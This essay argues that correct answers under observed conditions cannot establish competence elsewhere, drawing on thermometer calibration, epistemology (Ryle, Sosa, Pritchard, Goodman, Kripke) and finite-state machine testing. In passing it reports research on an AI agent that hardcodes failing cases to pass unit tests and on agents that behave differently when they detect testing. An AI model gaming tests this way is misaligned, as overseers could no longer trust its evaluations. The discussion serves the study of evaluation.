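# Why correct answers do not establish competence: agents that agree under normal conditions and differ under novel ones

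## The problem: two agents with the same correct answers

People judge competence mostly by answers. A school marks exam papers, a laboratory puts a thermometer in melting ice, and the pupil or instrument passes if the answers are right. Whether that inference is sound is an old question in epistemology, the study of knowledge, and it also arises in statistics, psychology and computer science. But two agents can give the same correct answers under ordinary conditions and still differ in how they would answer when conditions change, or in how sure they are of their answers. An agent here is anything that answers questions or responds to conditions, whether a person, an animal, an instrument or a program.

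A thermometer is about as simple as an agent can be. Thermometer A reads the true temperature, T, in degrees Celsius, and thermometer B reads 20 + 0.5(T − 20). In a room that a thermostat keeps at exactly 20 degrees, T − 20 is zero, so both thermometers always read 20. If the thermostat fails and the room warms to 30 degrees, A reads 30 and B reads 25. The limiting case is a thermometer stuck at 20, which doesn't respond to any change in the room.

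| True temperature | Thermometer A | Thermometer B | Stuck thermometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 30 | 25 | 20 |
| 40 | 40 | 30 | 20 |

All three follow the formula 20 + k(T − 20), with k equal to 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for the stuck instrument. The error is (k − 1)(T − 20), which is zero at T = 20 for any k, so even a thousand readings at 20 degrees give no information about k. Measurement specialists call k the instrument's sensitivity. *Sensitivity of a Measuring System*, a glossary entry from CEOS, an international committee on Earth observation satellites, defines sensitivity as the change in the reading divided by the change in the quantity measured.

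An agent here may be a thermometer, a pupil, a forecaster or a program. Its record is the list of conditions in which someone has observed it, with the answers it gave. Normal conditions are the range from which those observed cases came, in this example a room at 20 degrees. Novel conditions lie outside that range, though the agent may still have to act in them. Output-based verification means judging an agent only by whether the answers in its record are correct. The buyer of a thermometer usually wants to know about its competence, which is a standing ability to give correct answers across a stated range of conditions, including ones nobody has observed. Performance is what the agent does on a particular occasion, and it also depends on luck and circumstances. The stuck thermometer performs perfectly in the 20-degree room only because the thermostat keeps the room at that temperature.

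A real thermostat would let the room temperature drift, say between 19.2 and 20.8 degrees. B is then wrong by at most 0.4 of a degree and the stuck instrument by at most 0.8, so an inspector who tolerates an error of one degree will give all three instruments a perfect score. But at 20.8 degrees they read 20.8, 20.4 and 20, and anyone who looked at the raw readings over time would notice that one instrument's never changed. Output-based verification loses this information because it records only whether each reading was right or wrong. Some failures to tell agents apart come from scoring of this kind, and they are easy to fix by keeping the raw outputs. That fix doesn't help in the room at exactly 20 degrees, where all three readings are identical.

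The formula for B is made up, but real thermometers behave like this. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) describes a problem that early thermometer makers faced. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer, both set at the freezing and boiling points of water, may disagree at temperatures in between. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book of the same name by the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang, gives an example in which the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44, and one filled with water reads 26. All three read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, so a maker who checked them only at those two points would have found no errors in any of them.

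Novel conditions need not be extreme, although the 30-degree room might suggest otherwise. For these three instruments, the novel condition was 50 degrees, halfway between the only two temperatures at which anyone had checked them.

A stopped clock can give more exactly correct answers than one that runs slow, even though nobody would want it. Lewis Carroll compared the two in *The Two Clocks*. A clock that loses a minute a day must lose twelve hours, or 720 minutes, before it is right again, which takes nearly two years, while a stopped clock is right twice a day. *Beat the (Backward) Clock*, an article on theories of knowledge, traces a related example to Bertrand Russell, in which someone looks at a stopped clock when its hands happen to be correct and so forms a true belief. A working clock would have shown the same time. According to the article, the difference is that the working clock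 would have shown something else if the time had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* recounts a related comparison that David Armstrong drew in 1973 between a reliable belief and a reliable thermometer.

"Calibration" is the natural word for what B lacks, but it has two senses. In metrology, it relates the values a standard supplies to the readings an instrument gives at those values. CF Metrologie's *What is a calibration?* reproduces the official definition, which has this relation at its core. Response calibration extends the idea to any agent and describes how its answers change as conditions change. A's answers move one degree for each degree of change, while B's move half a degree, and testing at a single point on the scale can't reveal either rate.

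Confidence calibration is the match between the probabilities an agent states and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated person is 90 percent sure of each of a hundred statements, about ninety of them should be true. Two people could read the same wall thermometer for a month and write down the same correct temperatures, one 99 percent sure each time and the other 60 percent sure. The difference would be visible, and could be scored, only if they also wrote down their probabilities.

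Either sense can apply without the other. B's owner has never left the 20-degree room and is certain of every reading. The owner has been right every time, so this confidence fits the record perfectly, even though the instrument's response is poor. An owner who knows about B's fault might report in the hot room, "It reads 25, and I would give that a 2 percent chance of being right." The answer is wrong, but the owner's confidence in it is about where it should be.

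### Three strengths of sameness

Two agents said to give "the same answers" may have matched only in the cases somebody observed. They may still differ under normal conditions, on cases as ordinary as the ones in the test. *Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026), which argues that researchers should study how AI agents act as well as whether they succeed, describes two agents asked to fix a bug in a developer's code. To succeed, the code must pass the developer's unit tests, which each run a piece of the code and compare the result with the right one. One agent writes the specific failing cases into the code. The other works out the class of bug and repairs the algorithm. Both pass every test, but the first repair may well break on the next ordinary input of the same kind that isn't among the cases written into the code.

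More cases from the same range will tend to expose a patch like that. They don't help when the agents agree throughout normal conditions, as A and B do in the 20-degree room. An inspector who stays in the room could take readings for years without finding the difference, because it appears only in novel conditions. The French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault found a similar case in the 1840s when he compared mercury thermometers that differed only in their glass. In the figures reproduced in the NYU notes, a crystal thermometer and an ordinary glass one both read 100.00 at the boiling point of water. At 150 degrees, as measured by an air thermometer, they differed by only 0.6 of a degree, but at 350 the crystal one read 360.50 and the ordinary one 354.00. A laboratory that never heated anything past the boiling point would have had little reason to check which glass its thermometers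 were made of.

Normal conditions can also include something that nobody thought to record. In *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, Pritchard (2012) imagines a man called Temp who learns the temperature of a room from a thermometer on the wall. The thermometer is broken and its reading wanders at random, but a person hiding in the room controls the heating and makes the temperature match the reading whenever Temp looks. Temp is right every time. Pritchard judges that Temp still does not know the temperature, because the temperature follows the reading when the reading should follow the temperature. A log of readings and room temperatures would show that the two match, but it would not show the hidden helper. Temp is relying on a shortcut, a rule that gives correct answers under normal conditions by depending on something that need not hold elsewhere. His rule, "believe this thermometer", stops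 being reliable when the helper leaves.

Suppose, though, that the helper never goes home, and that we count helper, heating and thermometer together as one agent. If that agent would give the right reading in every possible situation, it has "the same answers" as a working thermometer in the strongest sense. With A and B, some hotter room would always have revealed a failure, but nobody can object that this agent will fail later. It can differ from the thermometer only in how it produces its answers, as when one clerk multiplies two numbers on paper and another looks the product up in a complete printed table. Whether such a difference bears on competence is a matter for argument, and further testing cannot settle it. The agents' confidence can still differ if they keep their probabilities private, but any probabilities they state are part of their answers and must match.

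Much confusion comes from mixing up these senses. A tester sees two agents give the same answers in a few hundred cases and reports that they "behave identically", and a reader takes this to mean on every input. Sampling can justify extending the result to the rest of normal conditions, but extending it to novel conditions needs some other support.

### The thesis

If a verdict depends only on an agent's record, two agents with the same record must get the same verdict. Suppose we are testing whether A and B are competent to measure temperatures from 0 to 40 degrees, and A is but B isn't. If we have only their identical readings from the 20-degree room, we must pass both or fail both, so we will be wrong about one of them.

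As logic this is trivial. It is worth spelling out because it holds however good V is. A panel of experts with nothing but the log in front of them is in the same position as a clerk with a checklist. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026)

 is a formal study of what one system can find out about another. In the proofs of *What Lies Beyond Perception*, identical behaviour gives every evaluator identical observations, since behaviour, filtered through the evaluator's own perception, is all that the evaluator ever receives.

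Agents that would produce the same record under a given set of tests are observationally equivalent under those tests. Agents whose answers vary by chance need a slightly different definition, because two of them will rarely produce the same log. Santos-Grueiro (2026) gives one in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, which is about testing whether language models hold to their intended objectives. Two hypotheses about an agent are equivalent under a test if they give every possible set of results the same probability, and then no decision rule that uses only observed behaviour can separate them. According to Cherep and colleagues, a measure of success fails to identify a property if two agents can get the same value on the measure but differ in the property. By that definition, readings at 20 degrees identify whether a thermometer is right at 20 degrees, but not how sensitive it is.

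Behaviour is still useful evidence. A clean record rules out many bad instruments, such as a thermometer that reads 23 in the 20-degree room. B's fault is also behavioural, and one reading at 30 degrees exposes it. That reading is a discriminating test, meaning one on which rival accounts of an agent predict different answers. If nothing is known about an agent in advance, though, some rival account survives any finite list of such tests. Santos-Grueiro says explicitly that the result limits what behavioural tests can support but does not make them uninformative. Cherep and colleagues do not want to replace tests of success, which they consider effective when the measure identifies the property of interest.

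The word "alone" in the thesis matters because people who check instruments professionally seldom rely on the record alone. The US standards institute NIST advises users to match the check to the range of use. According to NIST's *Mercury Thermometer Alternatives*, one reading in melting ice is enough for a digital thermometer that will be used only between about −50 and 100 degrees. NIST recommends a second check in steam for use above 100 degrees. It also recommends past calibration records and periodic recalibration for a range as wide as −196 to 500 degrees.

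A single reading can check a thermometer's whole range only because someone knows how thermometers go wrong. *Maintenance, Validation, and Recalibration of Liquid-in-Glass Thermometers* (Cross, Miller and colleagues, 2009) explains how fully calibrated mercury thermometers drift. Below 200 degrees, long-term drift comes mainly from a change in the volume of the glass bulb, which shifts every reading by the same amount. In one example, the correction at the ice point moves from −0.05 to −0.10 of a degree, so the user also lowers the corrections at 50, 100 and 150 degrees by 0.05, without taking measurements at those temperatures. Near 300 degrees and above, the narrow tube that holds the mercury column changes as well, so the errors may differ along the scale, and Cross and colleagues call for periodic recalibration.

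B has the wrong slope, which a uniform shift cannot cause. The ice check would happen to catch B, which reads 10 in melting ice, but it would miss a thermometer that read half the true temperature everywhere, since half of zero is zero. We can rule out that thermometer because the original calibration covered several temperatures and we know that the slope does not change as glass ages at moderate heat.

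## What a claim of competence says about unobserved cases

Most claims of competence go beyond the observed cases. A teacher who reports that a pupil can multiply two-digit numbers means that the pupil would get nearly all such problems right. There are 90 two-digit numbers, so there are 90 × 90 = 8,100 such problems, and a test of twenty questions leaves out 8,080 of them.

Competence is what philosophers call a disposition, a property that a thing has because of what it would do if certain conditions arose. Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, gives the example of brittle glass. A glass can be brittle without ever breaking, because to call it brittle is to say that it would shatter if struck. Similarly, an agent is competent over a range of conditions R if it would answer correctly in every condition in R, though in practice people allow a small share of errors. A claim of competence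 therefore covers all of R, including the conditions in which nobody has observed the agent.

In *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, Vetter distinguishes two views of what an ability is a disposition to do. On the first, it is a disposition to do what one intends to do. On the second, which goes back at least to Ryle, it is a disposition to succeed in what one does. Only the second could apply to a thermometer, which has no intentions. The first is useful for people, since a pupil who fails a test on purpose may still be able to pass it.

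### The road to Larisa and the rifle range

Plato's *Meno*, in Lamb's 1924 translation, gives an early example of two agents with the same correct answers. Socrates compares two guides to Larisa. One knows the road, while the other has never been there but has a correct opinion about the road. Socrates says the second will be just as good a guide. Meno objects that someone with knowledge will always find the way, but someone with right opinion will find it only sometimes. Socrates replies that a person whose opinion is always right will always be right, and Meno has to agree.

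Socrates wins this exchange by considering only cases in which the second guide still has the right opinion. Meno had other cases in mind, and Socrates soon turns to them. He compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which according to legend ran away unless somebody fastened them. He says that reasoning about causes fastens an opinion and turns it into knowledge, which stays. To extend Plato's example, suppose a stranger at a fork insists that the other road goes to Larisa. The guide who has walked the road will ignore the stranger, but the guide with only an opinion may well take the wrong turning. Without the stranger, either guide would have got a traveller safely to Larisa, and Socrates still maintains that right opinion is as useful as knowledge for action.

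Ryle describes two schoolboys who give the same correct answer to a multiplication problem. One works it out and the other answers by rote while thinking about cricket. Ryle denies that the difference has to be a hidden mental event that accompanies only one of the answers. We judge whether an act was intelligent by considering the person's abilities, which we learn about from what the person does elsewhere. A soldier who hits the bull's-eye may be lucky or skilled. A skilled soldier can hit it or come close again when the wind strengthens or the target moves. If the second shot goes wide, the next few will probably land closer to the centre. The soldier can also advise a neighbour on how to allow for the wind. A drunk who makes one brilliant move at chess would fail these kinds of checks. Most of the drunk's other moves break the rules or have no point, and the drunk could not explain the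 good one or even describe the threat it answered.

Ryle also distinguishes an intelligent capacity from a mere habit. A habit produces the same performance each time, whereas a mountaineer on icy rocks adjusts each step in light of the last few. People can show most competences in indefinitely many ways, so no one kind of answer fully tests them. Ryle describes a skater who insists that the ice will hold, and whose doubt shows only in keeping to the edge of the pond and calling the children away from the middle.

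Ryle thinks a modest number of varied performances is normally enough to settle beyond reasonable doubt whether someone can shoot. That is believable for soldiers, partly because spectators already know a lot about people. They know that hardly anyone corrects for a change of wind by accident five times in a row, and that a person who can shoot one day can usually shoot the next. The same five shots from an unfamiliar kind of agent would be weaker evidence of competence.

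Most of Ryle's examples are successes that may not reflect an ability. The linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence and performance is most useful for explaining why people fail at things they are able to do. Competence is what a speaker knows about a language, and performance is how the speaker uses that knowledge on a particular occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of native speakers who accidentally say "swimmed" or get lost in a long sentence with several nested clauses. They know the grammar, but their attention or working memory fails. An English speaker who has never learned Mandarin, by contrast, can't follow a Mandarin sentence because they don't know the language.

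Knowledge of this kind is not quite the same as a standing ability to give correct answers. A speaker may know every rule needed to understand a sentence with forty nested clauses and still never manage to understand one. The speaker has the ability over a range of ordinary sentences but lacks it over a range that includes such heavily nested ones.

### Skill, shape and situation

The philosopher Ernest Sosa has an account that covers both luck and bad circumstances. Its key concept, in *Mind-World Relations* (2015), is aptness, which is success that manifests the agent's competence. An arrow may hit the target because the archer shot well, or because a gust of wind corrected a bad shot. Only the first hit is apt. In *the virtue epistemologist*, an interview with Marshall, Sosa finds the same idea in Aristotle, who observed that a person can produce something grammatical by chance or under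 someone else's supervision, while a proficient person does it from their own knowledge of grammar.

Sosa divides a complete competence into three parts. The seat, or skill, is what stays with the agent, such as an archer's trained eye and arm. Shape is the agent's condition at the time, such as being sober and alert. Situation is the surroundings, such as the light and the distance to the target. A sleeping archer has the skill but is not in the right shape. An alert archer in total darkness has both but is not in the right situation.

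Distinguishing these parts helps explain what philosophers call masked dispositions. A glass packed in thick foam is still brittle, even though it won't break if someone drops it. "It would break if something struck it" is therefore too simple a definition of brittleness. Similarly, the archer in the dark would not hit the target if she tried, although she has lost none of her skill. In Sosa's scheme, she still has the seat of the competence and lacks only the situation. In other cases, like Temp's, the circumstances make up for an ability that the agent lacks.

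### Being right by luck

In Russell's example of the stopped clock, a person reads the dial correctly, but the hands show the right time only by coincidence, so the person's true belief is not apt. If we allow an error of five minutes either way, a stopped clock with a twelve-hour dial is right for 20 of the 1,440 minutes in a day, or about 1.4 percent. But if the hands stopped at 8:20, a commuter who passes at 8:20 every morning could read the right time from it for years.

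Alvin Goldman published a harder case in 1976 and credited it to Carl Ginet. A driver who is good at recognising barns sees one in a field and correctly believes it is a barn. The driver doesn't know that it is the only real barn there and the rest are façades that look exactly like barns from the road. Nothing went wrong with the judgement itself, but many philosophers still refuse to call the belief knowledge, because the driver would have said "barn" just as readily in front of a façade.

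The usual diagnosis is that the belief isn't safe. A belief is safe if the agent could not easily have been wrong, meaning that in slightly different situations, the beliefs the agent would form in the same way are also true. The words "in the same way" are needed for cases like arithmetic. 7 × 8 = 56 could not have been false, so a wild guess of 56 would be safe if we asked only whether that answer could have been wrong. But the guesser might easily have said 54, so the guess is unsafe.

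The driver might easily have looked at a façade, and someone who glances at a stopped clock might easily have glanced at it ten minutes later, so neither belief is safe. Temp's beliefs about the temperature are safe, because the helper keeps the room at whatever temperature the thermometer shows. But Temp still lacks the ability to find out the temperature from that thermometer, so safety isn't enough for competence. Pritchard, who devised the Temp case, holds that knowledge requires both safety and ability.

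| Case | Is the success due to the agent's ability? | Could the agent easily have been wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Careful reader, working thermometer | Yes | No |
| Stopped clock at the right moment | No | Yes |
| Real barn among façades | Disputed | Yes |
| Temp and the hidden helper | No | No |

Pino (2025), in *Competencia, Seguridad y Situación en el Fiabilismo de Virtudes*, describes two camps. "Robust" reliabilists hold that a belief is knowledge when it is apt and results from a reliable competence, and "modest" ones add safety as a separate condition. Pino argues that safety is already part of what the robust camp means by competence. In the barn case, if competence includes being in a suitable situation, we can say that the driver isn't fully competent, because a field full of façades is a bad place to judge barns by eye. A critic could reply that the driver was looking at a real barn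 in good light, and that façades elsewhere in the field do not change that.

Even when a belief is safe, we may learn little from it about novel conditions, because safety concerns only situations close to the actual one. If the thermostat in thermometer B's room is very dependable, B's owner could not easily be wrong about the temperature, but B is still a bad thermometer for the range from 0 to 40.

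### The range belongs in the claim

Goldman's driver can tell barns from houses and haystacks, but not from good façades seen from the road. Whether the driver can "really" recognise barns has no answer until the people arguing about it say which of these they mean. Ryle's boy who answers by rote is similar. If he has memorised the tables up to 12 × 12, he is competent over those 144 problems, and there is no need to be grudging about it. He just isn't competent over all 8,100 problems with two-digit numbers. (Whether someone who had memorised all of those could multiply, or could only remember, is a question about process.)

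Someone who chooses the range after seeing the results can make almost anything look competent. The stuck thermometer is always right in rooms at exactly 20 degrees, and the stopped clock is always right at 8:20. In the interview with Marshall, Sosa imagines an archer who shoots only when the target is a foot away. The archer would be highly reliable, but Sosa calls this an unimpressive competence because it has so little breadth. Sosa also considers it a fault to pass up a shot that would have succeeded reliably enough, or to take one that wouldn't. An examiner who counted only the shots taken would miss the first fault. So it is better for the user to state the range in advance, based on what the agent will have to do.

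### Failing with the ability intact

A wrong answer also does not always mean that the ability is missing. Babies drop their toys with no apparent concern for gravity, but Firestone points out that this could be because they have poor control of their hands, not because they don't know that unsupported things fall. Psychologists avoided this problem by showing infants puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others seemed to float. The infants stared measurably longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. Firestone takes this to mean that they knew about gravity all along. That seems a strong conclusion to draw from looking times, but the test did remove the need for skilful hands.

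When researchers remove an obstacle and the failure persists, the case for a missing competence gets stronger. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers don't learn to speak, but this may be only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore had human parents raise a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. According to Firestone, we might then feel safer concluding that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

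Firestone wants the same care with machines. Some image-recognition programs of the 2010s confidently labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". The programs had to pick from a fixed list of labels and could not answer "none of these", which makes the answer less bizarre. When Zhou and Firestone showed people such patterns and made them choose from the programs' labels too, the people agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.

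Millière and Rathkopf (2024) make a similar case about language models in *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition*. They define competence as a system's capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, and they warn that "auxiliary factors" unrelated to the ability under test can cause failures. The form of the question can be such a factor. To test whether a model is sensitive to grammar, a tester can ask it which sentence is better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", or can instead compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences. Hu and Frank found that comparing the probabilities directly often gave better results.

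A model's accuracy can also depend on whether it can produce text before answering. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment in which a model had to decide whether any three numbers in a set added up to zero. It was always right when it could first produce a string of meaningless dots, but its accuracy stayed at baseline when it had to answer immediately. Unequal preparation can also distort comparisons between people and models. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen gave models a few worked examples first, the models matched or outperformed the people.

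Explanations like these are worth little unless someone tests them, because an agent's defender can blame any failure on some interference. Critics of Chomsky's distinction complained that "performance" had become a wastebasket for awkward data. "Ideal conditions" can be abused in the same way if it just means whatever conditions the agent succeeds in. The defender has to name an obstacle that someone can remove to see whether the failure goes away. The infants' failure went away in this kind of test, but Nim's did not.

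People may not agree on what the obstacle is. In 2023, Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched or beat the average person on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, saw the models' scores fall, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the shuffled puzzles also require counting, which those models did badly unless they could run code. Mitchell answered that people solve them without counting. Millière and Rathkopf lean towards Webb's side, because people also have to keep track of steps through the alphabet, though they can look back at the printed letters. No one disputes that the scores fell. The disagreement is largely about whether "reasoning by analogy" should cover puzzles that also need counting, and so about the range of cases the claim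 covers.

### The inference, premise by premise

The step from a clean record to competence over a range R has three premises:

1. The agent's answers in the observed cases were correct.
2. They were correct because of some standing feature of the agent, and not because of luck or outside help.
3. That feature would also produce correct answers in the rest of R.

Anyone who knows the right answers can check premise 1 against the record. Premise 2 is false of the drunk chess player, who was lucky, and of Temp's thermometer, which had a hidden helper. A long and varied record can make luck very unlikely, but it may not reveal such a helper. Thermometer B satisfies both premises. It reads 20 in the 20-degree room without help, because of a standing feature, the formula it always follows. If R runs from 0 to 40 degrees, only premise 3 is false of B.

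Only premise 3 needs support from outside the record, because it is about cases the record doesn't contain. Users of old mercury thermometers get that support from what they know about glass, and Ryle's spectators get it from what they know about people. A tester who drew the observed cases at random from the whole of R can instead rely on knowing how the sample was chosen. A tester without any such support is assuming that the remaining cases will go the same way.

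Similarly, a wrong answer does not establish incompetence. Even in a case that belongs to R, something other than a lack of ability may have caused the error, and we can't identify the cause from the wrong answer alone. The cause makes no difference, however, when the obstacle is itself part of R. A hospital that needs a surgeon for night shifts can't excuse mistakes at three in the morning by saying that the surgeon operates well when rested.

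## Why no finite record identifies an unknown agent

A tester might hope that a long enough or clever enough record could do without outside support. The following argument denies this for any agent and any set of tests:

1. A record is finite.
2. For any finite record of an agent, there is another possible agent that would have produced the same record but would answer differently in some later case.
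3. A verdict that depends only on the record must be the same for both agents.

So no such verdict can establish how an unknown agent will answer in every later case. Thermometers A and B illustrate premise 3. Premise 1 holds even when the range of questions is finite. An examiner could ask for all 144 products in the multiplication tables up to 12 × 12, but a pupil who gets them all right on Monday may get some wrong on Friday, and a claim that the pupil knows the tables covers Friday as well.

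The second premise is the controversial one. For instruments with no memory, proving it takes only school algebra. Suppose a maker checks a thermometer at the temperatures t₁, t₂, …, tₘ and every reading is right. An instrument that reads T + c(T − t₁)(T − t₂)…(T − tₘ) at temperature T would pass the same checks for any value of c, because the extra term is zero at each of those temperatures. With checks at 0 and 100 degrees and c = 0.0024, it reads 44 at 50 degrees, much like the alcohol thermometer in Chang's example. A further check at 50 would rule out this instrument, but another formula would pass all three checks.

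### Moore's theorem

The American mathematician Edward Moore proved premise 2 for finite-state machines, a large class of machines with memory, in his 1956 paper *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*. A finite-state machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states. The input and the current state determine its output and its next state, which may be the same one. The tester sees the inputs and outputs but not the states. Moore's Theorem 2 says that for any machine S and any experiment on it, there are other machines that would have given the same results, although some further experiment would distinguish them from S.

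The proof constructs such a machine, T. Suppose S has n states and the experiment lasts k steps. T has n(k + 1) states, made up of k + 1 copies of each state of S, numbered 0 to k. It starts in a copy numbered 0. At each step it gives the output S would give and moves to the state S would move to, but in the copy with the next number up. After k steps it is in a copy numbered k. From then on it stays among the copies numbered k and gives a different output from S at every step. So T matches S on every input sequence of up to k steps, and differs at step k + 1. The tester cannot distinguish T from S by repeating the experiment with other sequences, or by choosing each input after seeing the last output, as long as every run starts afresh and stops within k steps.

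Take a machine S that reads a string of 0s and 1s and says after each symbol whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. It needs two states, which we can also call "even" and "odd". If k = 3, T has 2 × 4 = 8 states. Suppose both machines start at "even" and receive the string 1011:

| Step | Input | S answers | T answers | T's next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | odd | odd | odd, copy 1 |
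| 2 | 0 | odd | odd | odd, copy 2 |
| 3 | 1 | even | even | even, copy 3 |
| 4 | 1 | odd | even | odd, copy 3 |

T gets all eight possible three-symbol strings right, but from the fourth step on, its answers are always the reverse of the correct ones. An ordinary counter that made one mistake at the fourth step and then continued counting correctly would behave the same way.

For every record there is a rival that fits it, but no single rival fits every record. A fourth symbol exposes this T, but a ten-state machine that first goes wrong at the fifth would still pass. The theorem shows only that the record doesn't exclude such a machine, not how likely anyone is to meet one.

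### Grue and quus

The philosopher Nelson Goodman published a version of the problem in 1955, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. Pick a time t, say midnight tonight. A thing is "grue" if someone examined it before t and it is green, or if nobody examined it before t and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green, so every one of them is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the record equally well, but they disagree about an emerald that someone digs up and examines for the first time tomorrow. (No emerald has to change colour. If that one is grue, it was blue all along.)

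Moore's theorem shows only that a rival exists. Goodman's example also undermines the usual rule for choosing between rivals, which is to expect more of the same. Tomorrow's emerald could be the same as the others in being green or in being grue, and the record doesn't determine which kind of sameness to expect.

Goodman argues that whether a color word's definition mentions a date depends on which words we start with, so the date in the definition of "grue" is no reason to reject it. He introduces a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise", so their definition of "green" would mention a date. Goodman's own solution is to prefer words that people have already used in many successful predictions. That describes our practice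 well enough, but it is hard to see why the history of our vocabulary should make an emerald first examined after t more likely to be green.

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) defines x quus y as x + y when both numbers are below 57, and as 5 otherwise. A pupil could correctly answer all 3,249 (57 × 57) sums of two numbers from 0 to 56 and still answer "5" to 68 + 57.

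Kripke's sceptic goes further and asks what makes it true that someone who has never added such large numbers meant plus by "+", and not quus. Remembering being told to count out two heaps, push them together and count the result doesn't settle it, because "count" can also be interpreted in deviant ways. Kripke argues that even a complete account of how the person is disposed to answer would not settle it, because people are disposed to make mistakes, and some numbers are too long for anyone to add. Competence as defined here does not depend on solving this puzzle about meaning. An examiner who wants correct sums up to 100 can fail the pupil for answering "5", whatever the pupil meant. But the puzzle matters to anyone who wants to say which rule the pupil learned.

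T changes its behaviour after a certain number of steps, quus departs from addition once the numbers reach a certain size, and grue depends on a date. An agent can also change its behaviour when it sees signs that it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro proves that when agents can respond to such signs, good behaviour in finitely many tests shows only that an agent belongs to a class whose members all behave well in those tests but may behave differently elsewhere.

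### Limiting the candidates

The main reply, which Moore also makes, is that a tester never has to consider every conceivable agent. A tester who knows the maximum number of states a machine can have may be able to identify it.

According to *Testing of automata* (Grunsky, 1998), Moore proved that the input strings of length 2n − 1 are enough to check a machine with n states against all machines with at most n states. Our even-or-odd machine has two states, so the strings have length 3, and they are the same eight strings that T passed. They can't distinguish S from T, but passing them proves that the machine is S if the tester knows that it has at most two states and can restart it before each string. The record is the same in both situations, and only what the tester knew beforehand is different.

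The proof fails if the tester allows for one more state. For example, a machine could count correctly up to the second 1 and then enter a third state. If a 1 comes next, the machine handles it correctly. If a 0 comes next, it correctly answers "even" but moves to the state for "odd". This machine gets all eight three-symbol strings right, but given 1100, it answers odd, even, even, odd, and the last answer should be even.

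M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Tsun Chow in 1978 independently found a much more efficient way to choose the tests. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which uses two sets of strings. The first set contains strings that together bring the specified machine into each of its states, and the second contains strings that distinguish those states by the answers they produce. Each test joins a string from the first set to one from the second, with up to e + 1 arbitrary symbols in between, where e is the number of extra states the tester allows.

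For the even-or-odd machine with no extra states, the method leaves three strings, 00, 100 and 110, once we drop any that are the beginnings of others. These three are enough. The machine answers "even" to a 0 at the start and "odd" to a 0 after a 1, so the 1 must have moved it to a different state. Since there are only two states, the tester has found both, and the remaining symbols check where each input leads. With one extra state allowed, there are six strings, including 1100, which detects the three-state machine. With two, there are twelve. In this example, the number of strings for e extra states is 3 × 2ᵉ, so ten extra states need 3,072 tests and twenty need more than three million.

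In general, the number of tests grows in proportion to n² × iᵉ⁺¹, where i is the number of possible inputs. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (Larrauri and Bloem, 2022) explains that the arbitrary symbols in the middle cause this growth and that no method can avoid them in the worst case. A machine with a few extra states can work like a combination lock, behaving perfectly until it receives one particular sequence of inputs. A tester who doesn't know the sequence may have to try every possible sequence.

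In the method described in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (Chow, 1978), the tester first estimates the bound on the number of states, using human judgement. Chow was checking software designs on paper, so the unknown machine was the correct design, and the tester had to guess how many states it might have. In three trials, Chow assumed that it had no more states than the design under test. A graphics command language with seven states and 18 inputs needed about 400 tests, which revealed eight errors. A module of a process-control system, with five states and four inputs, needed 48 tests, which revealed a subtle error that some standard ways of covering every branch of a program could have missed. A telephone system needed 135 tests, but Chow had carefully checked only a few of them and had found no errors.

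These are good results, but they depend on the guess. In *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, Vaandrager and Melse (2024) doubt that a tester who can't see inside a machine usually has a sensible basis for a small guess. A programmer who adds a single yes-or-no variable may double the number of states. One of their examples is a model of the network software in the FreeBSD operating system, with 55 states and 13 inputs. Doubling it would add 55 states, and by the formula above, allowing for them would multiply the number of tests by 13⁵⁵, a 62-digit number.

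Vaandrager and Melse instead assume that every state of the machine, including any extra ones, lies within a few steps of the states that the tester already knows how to reach. For the FreeBSD model, a limit of two steps admits machines with up to 9,309 states. They prove that several established methods, including the one from Vasilevskii and Chow, already detect every fault in this much larger class. This assumption seems more believable for real software than a small bound on the number of states, because many bugs appear soon after some ordinary sequence of actions. But the assumption excludes a machine like T built for a thousand-step experiment, whose faulty states are a thousand steps from the start.

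### The appeal to simplicity

Most people who reject T do so because a simpler machine fits the record, not because they have a particular bound in mind. Choosing the simplest machine that fits gives the right result in this example, since the correct machine has two states, the one that fails on 1100 has three, and T has eight. It is harder to say why simplicity should be a guide to the truth.

One argument for preferring simple hypotheses is that doing so has worked well before. But that past success is also a finite record, and it equally supports a grue-like rival that agrees with "simple hypotheses are true" until midnight tonight and differs afterward. Another argument is that simple hypotheses are easier to state and refute, which is a good reason to test them first but only a weak reason to believe them. Assigning simpler hypotheses higher probabilities in advance makes the preference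 precise without justifying it.

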